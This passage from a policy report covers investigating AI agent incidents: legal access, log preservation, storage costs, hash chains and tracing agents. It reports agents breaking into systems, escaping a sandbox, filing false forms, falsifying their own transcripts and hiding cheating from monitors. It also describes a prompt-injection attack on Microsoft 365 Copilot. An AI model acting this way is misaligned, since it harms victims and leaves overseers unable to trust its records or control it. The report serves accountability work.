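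Copying a model's weights onto a government computer would give thieves a second place to steal them. Investigators can avoid this by querying and rerunning the model on the developer's machines, but they would then need proof that the developer had not substituted a better-behaved version. One solution is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the weights file that changes if anyone alters the file. Investigators could compare the hash of the model under test with the hash from the time of the incident, if the developer recorded one.

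Privacy matters most when a customer was using the agent, because the transcript may contain medical details or passwords. A law could let officials read transcripts from tests and internal use, where most of the 2026 incidents began, but require a court order for customers' transcripts. Test logs can also contain other people's data, such as the user data Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded, so investigators would need rules for removing or sealing it.

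The US Constitution limits inspections more tightly than subpoenas. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. An inspection warrant requires less evidence than a criminal search warrant, so the requirement need not block an inquiry. The court has made exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales, but AI development probably does not qualify yet. Placing evaluators inside a company permanently would be harder to defend than a single visit after an incident. Congress could make access a condition of a licence, as it is for nuclear plants, though developers might challenge that.

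*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) suggests that the main safeguard for document demands is a chance to seek neutral review. The Supreme Court held that hotels must have that chance before the city punishes them for refusing to show their guest records. An AI law could give developers a few days to ask a judge to review a demand, while requiring them to preserve the evidence.

Companies may also argue that a reporting duty violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Lawmakers can reduce this legal risk by asking for facts, such as which systems an agent entered and when. A requirement to report whether a model "materially increased catastrophic risk" is easier to challenge because it asks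 for an opinion.

Political misuse is harder to prevent. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi noted that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. The timing does not prove that the agency singled Anthropic out, since OpenAI had also received a subpoena and Anthropic had recently disclosed that its agents had filed false forms with the State Department. But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's AI task force, so a company could reasonably doubt that the inquiry was independent of the president.

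A government can also misuse its authority by stopping an inquiry. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel modelled on the NTSB, investigated a major breach of Microsoft's email service without subpoena power. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into US phone companies. The administration did not need Congress's permission because the board had been created by executive order.

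A statute could reduce both dangers by setting the same trigger for every developer and letting courts review the resulting demands. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that enforcement should also stay decentralised, with state attorneys general and private lawsuits backing up any specialist agency. AI companies could not then escape scrutiny by capturing one federal regulator. However, a developer might face overlapping demands after the same incident, a burden officials could reduce by sharing one set of evidence.

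Access is of little use to an agency whose staff cannot interpret what they find. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says pre-release testing would bind developers only as far as the Commerce Department's testing centre had the staff and tools to keep up with new models. It adds that, with only about five frontier labs, the government could assess models faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors could.

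Five labs is a manageable number for incident investigators, but the states have almost no capacity to investigate yet. New York's small office can pay for specialists with its levy on large developers. A state without a levy could borrow investigators, under conflict-of-interest rules, until it has trained its own.

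## Preserving the records of an agent incident

Investigators with access to a developer's systems can learn little about an incident if the developer has already deleted the logs. No state frontier AI law required Anthropic to keep the transcripts in which it found Claude's January 2026 break-in.

### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, such as a malicious web page or a tool with too many privileges. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handles its inputs, such as overlooking a warning. The term "cognitive error" describes observable behaviour and does not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

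To test these explanations, they want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. The table also lists records of the network and the developer's staff, which help explain why nobody stopped the agent.

| Record | Question it answers | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and transcripts | What did people ask for, and at which step did the agent depart from it? | Testing contractor |
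| Tool calls and results | Which commands or messages did the agent send, and what came back? | Tool provider |
| Exact model version | Which model acted, and can investigators test the same one? | Usually nobody |
| Surrounding software | Did the program linking the model to its tools hide an error or pass on a bad command? | Whoever built the program |
| Permissions | What could the agent reach, and who allowed it? | Cloud provider |
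| Network logs | Which outside machines did the agent contact, and when? | Victim or cloud provider |
| Monitor alerts | Did anything flag the behaviour, and who saw the alert? | Security vendor |
| Staff messages | What did people know, and why did they let the run continue? | Usually nobody |
| Earlier test results | Had the model done something similar before? | Outside evaluator |

A description of events is not enough to explain why an agent misbehaved. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public notices did not explain why Copilot complied. It may have mistaken the attacker's text for the user's request, or identified the text as malicious and followed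 it anyway. To find out which, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and a record of how Microsoft changed its defences.

Investigators also need a history of changes to the model. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the problem might have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. An investigator who had only the final version could not have separated their effects.

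Similar gaps left the public with unanswered questions about the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the models had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. Answering those questions requires the sandbox's settings, the transcripts and the old alerts, but a developer doesn't have to include any of these in a state incident report.

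### Why a rerun cannot replace the records

A language model usually chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and a number called the seed starts the random sequence. An investigator who knows both can reproduce the original run more closely, but small differences in hardware arithmetic can still change a token. One different token can lead to a different command, and the runs then diverge.

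Suppose an agent takes 200 steps before breaking into a system, and a rerun has a 99% chance of matching the original at each step. A rerun from the beginning has about a 13% chance of matching all 200 steps (0.99²⁰⁰). If investigators have the full transcript, they can start ten steps before the break-in, and the chance of matching the remaining steps is about 90% (0.99¹⁰). Anthropic needed the transcripts to restart its models from chosen points in this way.

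The agent's environment changes too. Hugging Face has fixed the vulnerability that OpenAI's agents used. Those agents also read each other's messages, so rerunning one alone would leave out part of what influenced it. Investigators can give the model recorded tool responses instead of live ones, but this stops working once the model tries something the original agent did not.

Asking the model to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute for preserved records. A model questioned later does not remember the event. Given the transcript, it can only interpret it as an outsider would. The reasoning it wrote during the run is better evidence, but Ezell and colleagues warn that this reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. They also cite research showing that penalising models for writing about cheating can teach them to hide it. Investigators should therefore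 check what a model wrote against logs it could not edit.

### What the state laws require developers to keep

The state AI laws lack rules on investigation, and LaRoche argued in Lawfare in September 2026 that they also do not specify what evidence developers must keep. The texts of the three laws support this claim, although the retention rules they contain do cover documents, but not logs.

If a developer redacts part of a document that SB 53 requires it to publish, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The New York and Illinois acts have the same rule. A developer that redacts a paragraph of its safety framework about how it isolates tests must keep that paragraph for five years, but the acts would let it delete the transcripts of a test in which an agent escaped. The rule does not cover incident reports either, because developers send those to the state privately.

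From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to keep an unredacted copy of each yearly audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but this doesn't help if the company has already deleted them.

New York's original act would have required developers to keep unredacted safety protocols while a model was deployed and for five years afterward, according to the National Law Review. Developers would also have had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The March 2026 amendment removed both duties, which were the closest any of the three laws came to requiring developers to keep test evidence.

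New York's office could restore some of this by rule. Its power to add requirements expressly covers reporting and publication but not record-keeping, so a developer might challenge a direct order to keep logs. It would be easier to defend a rule requiring a second incident report that describes what the logs showed, since a developer would have to keep the logs to write it.

If a large developer voluntarily promises in its safety framework to keep its agents' logs for a year, it could face a penalty for deleting them sooner.

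European rules go further for companies that have signed the EU's code of practice. These companies must include a root cause analysis in their incident reports and keep all related documentation for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A company could still argue that "documentation" means its analysis and not every raw transcript.

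### Duties to preserve evidence for lawsuits

All three state acts leave duties under other laws in place. The most important for evidence is the general rule in US litigation that a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If the company loses irreplaceable electronic records because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve them, a federal judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, only with proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

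Courts enforce this duty. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats in an antitrust case about its app store. Google had let employees decide which chats to keep and automatically deleted many of the others after 24 hours. An AI developer with the same practice could lose the messages in which staff discussed whether to stop a test.

OpenAI very probably had a duty to preserve evidence by 20 July 2026, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The case for a duty beginning in late May, when a team first saw an agent reach the internet, is much weaker because nobody outside the company had an obvious claim then. A near miss with no victim may create no duty. Where the duty does exist, it covers only evidence relevant to the expected lawsuit.

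The prospect of a lawsuit can encourage or discourage record-keeping. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (2026), warns that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards, so companies should document how they control risks. But a company that expects its logs to look bad has a reason to delete them early, and it can usually do this lawfully by following a routine deletion schedule before any claim is anticipated.

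### Routine logs and holds

Routine logging records every run as it happens and keeps the record for a set period. A hold suspends deletion after an event. Developers need both, because a hold cannot preserve records that were never made or have already been deleted.

An agent might break into a company on 1 March without its developer discovering the break-in until 1 June. If the developer deletes logs after 30 days, a hold on deletion that starts on 1 June saves only the logs from 2 May onwards, and the record of the break-in has already been gone for two months. A hold also can't save tool calls that the developer never logged. The commentary *Forensic Debt* (2026) blames companies for deploying agents before anyone has built logging for them.

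The title refers to the gap between what a company's agents can do and its ability to prove what they did.

Alaska Airlines had the opposite problem, because its cockpit recorder was working but nobody stopped it from recording over the evidence.

Anthropic and Google took months to discover Claude's January break-in and Gemini's May break-in, so a 30-day limit on keeping logs would have been too short. These delays probably understate how long break-ins can go unnoticed, because a developer that deletes its logs after 30 days will never find an older break-in by searching them. Keeping test and internal-use logs for one year would have covered every delay known from 2026, and keeping them for two years would allow for slower discoveries.

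A hold should start before anyone has confirmed the cause of the incident. One sensible trigger is an alert serious enough for staff to consider stopping a run, as OpenAI's responders did on 27 June. The hold should cover every record in the table above, including staff messages. If the developer has to report the incident, a state office should decide when the hold ends.

### What storage would cost

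The figures below are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month and that the developer keeps one copy for five years.

| Record | Assumptions | Size | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of 1,000 runs | 5 million tokens per run, 4 bytes per token | 20 gigabytes | $24 |
| Screenshots from those runs | 1,000 per run, 500 kilobytes each | 500 gigabytes | $600 |
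| One model's weights | 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | $2,400 |
| Internal activations from those runs | 2 megabytes per token | 10 petabytes | $12 million |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. Researchers can study them for signs of what influenced a decision. If a model had 100 layers and each produced 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, it would generate 2 megabytes of activations per token, 500,000 times as much data as the text.

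Developers rarely need to save the activations. If investigators have the weights and the exact text, they can rerun the text through the model and compute nearly the same activations for the moments that matter. Developers can therefore save two terabytes of weights instead of most of the 10 petabytes of activations.

Storing text costs little, even for a very large collection. If the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched averaged 50,000 tokens each, they would take up about 96 terabytes and cost roughly $1,900 a month to store. Tool calls, alerts, permissions, software settings and staff messages are also mostly text. A law could require a company with $500 million in revenue to keep all of these records without noticeably increasing its storage costs.

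The rule for weights should be narrower, because developers save many intermediate versions during training. Keeping 1,000 of them for five years would cost about $2.4 million under the same assumptions. A law could require developers to keep only the versions involved in a reportable incident or subject to a hold. It would be better to preserve activations, complete copies of network traffic and images of every test machine only through short holds after an alert.

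Besides paying for storage, developers have to keep old transcripts searchable and protect them, because they can contain working attack methods and stolen passwords. These costs are harder to estimate than storage, but developers already have to secure their model weights, which are at least as attractive to thieves.

### Making records hard to alter

Some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts during the July tests. A separate system that agents can't reach should therefore record their commands and network connections. Investigators can then compare a transcript with the system's log to see whether the agent reported a different command from the one it ran.

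Investigators also need a way to detect whether a developer has altered its logs. A hash, the short code that can prove a weights file is unchanged, can do the same for logs. In a hash chain, each entry's code is calculated from that entry and the previous code, so changing an entry changes its code and every later code. A developer could send the latest code to a state office each day. At 32 bytes a day, five years of codes would take up less than 60 kilobytes, and they would not reveal the logs' contents to the office.

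If the developer later handed over altered logs, the codes would not match. The method cannot show that an entry was true when the system recorded it, or that the system recorded everything. Copies held by a victim, a contractor or a cloud provider are the best check for omissions.

### Tracing an agent to its developer

Hugging Face was unsure whose agents had attacked it, which shows why GovAI wants more reliable ways to trace agents. One way is to label an agent in advance, and another is to keep records for tracing it afterwards.

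*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) discusses identifiers that tool providers could use to decide which agents to serve. A developer might attach to each request a signed identifier naming the company and the test run, and the website would save the identifier in its log. The State Department could then have seen immediately that Claude had submitted the incomplete visa forms. Identifiers would be much less useful against an agent that logs in with stolen credentials, because the agent could leave them out.

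To trace such an agent, a developer can send all of its agents' traffic through one monitored gateway and record each connection's time, destination and the run that made it. A victim could then supply the time of the attack and the network address it saw, and the developer could search its records for a match. This would not work if the agent escaped the gateway, but the company that rented out the machine might still know which customer was using it.

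An agent may also act under many identities. *Forensic Debt* describes an agent that has keys, tokens and roles scattered across several companies and takes hundreds of actions in seconds. Giving each run its own credentials would make those actions easier to connect. *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that investigators may also have to combine several agents' logs when one agent continues another's work.

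A victim still needs to know which developer to ask. New York's disclosure statements will give the state a contact at every large frontier developer, so the office could send a victim's details to all of them at once. The act does not set a deadline for developers to reply, but the office could try to add one by rule.

Identifying the developer does not settle who was at fault. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that an agent can carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted, properly logged-in user. A trusted tool can also contribute to an incident if an attacker's hidden instructions have hijacked the agent using it. Investigators would need the user's instructions and the agent's permissions to tell these cases from one in which the agent acted on its own.

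### Customers' privacy and deletion promises

Customer transcripts are more sensitive than records of tests and internal use, and keeping them all for years in case an agent misbehaves would create a large new target for thieves.

Developers have also promised to delete much of this data. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers zero data retention, under which they store nothing by default.

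These promises usually make an exception for legal duties. In May 2025, for example, a federal magistrate judge in a copyright case involving The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. The duty to keep new conversations ended in September. The order shows how broad a legal hold can become when nobody has set its limits beforehand.

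A frontier AI law could set narrower limits by letting developers keep their normal deletion schedule for customer data but requiring them to preserve the records of affected sessions once they detect an incident. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention where the risk is higher, for example when an agent can make purchases with a user's account. They also recommend replacing users' names with anonymous identifiers in the logs and redacting sensitive details from incident reports, while keeping the fuller version for investigators.

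Zero data retention is the hardest case because there is nothing for a freeze to preserve. Developers could keep a record without the content of the conversation, such as the time, the model version, the tools the agent used and the outside systems it contacted. If an agent broke into a hospital's network, that record could link the intrusion to the developer and the customer's account, but it could not show whether the customer had asked for the attack.
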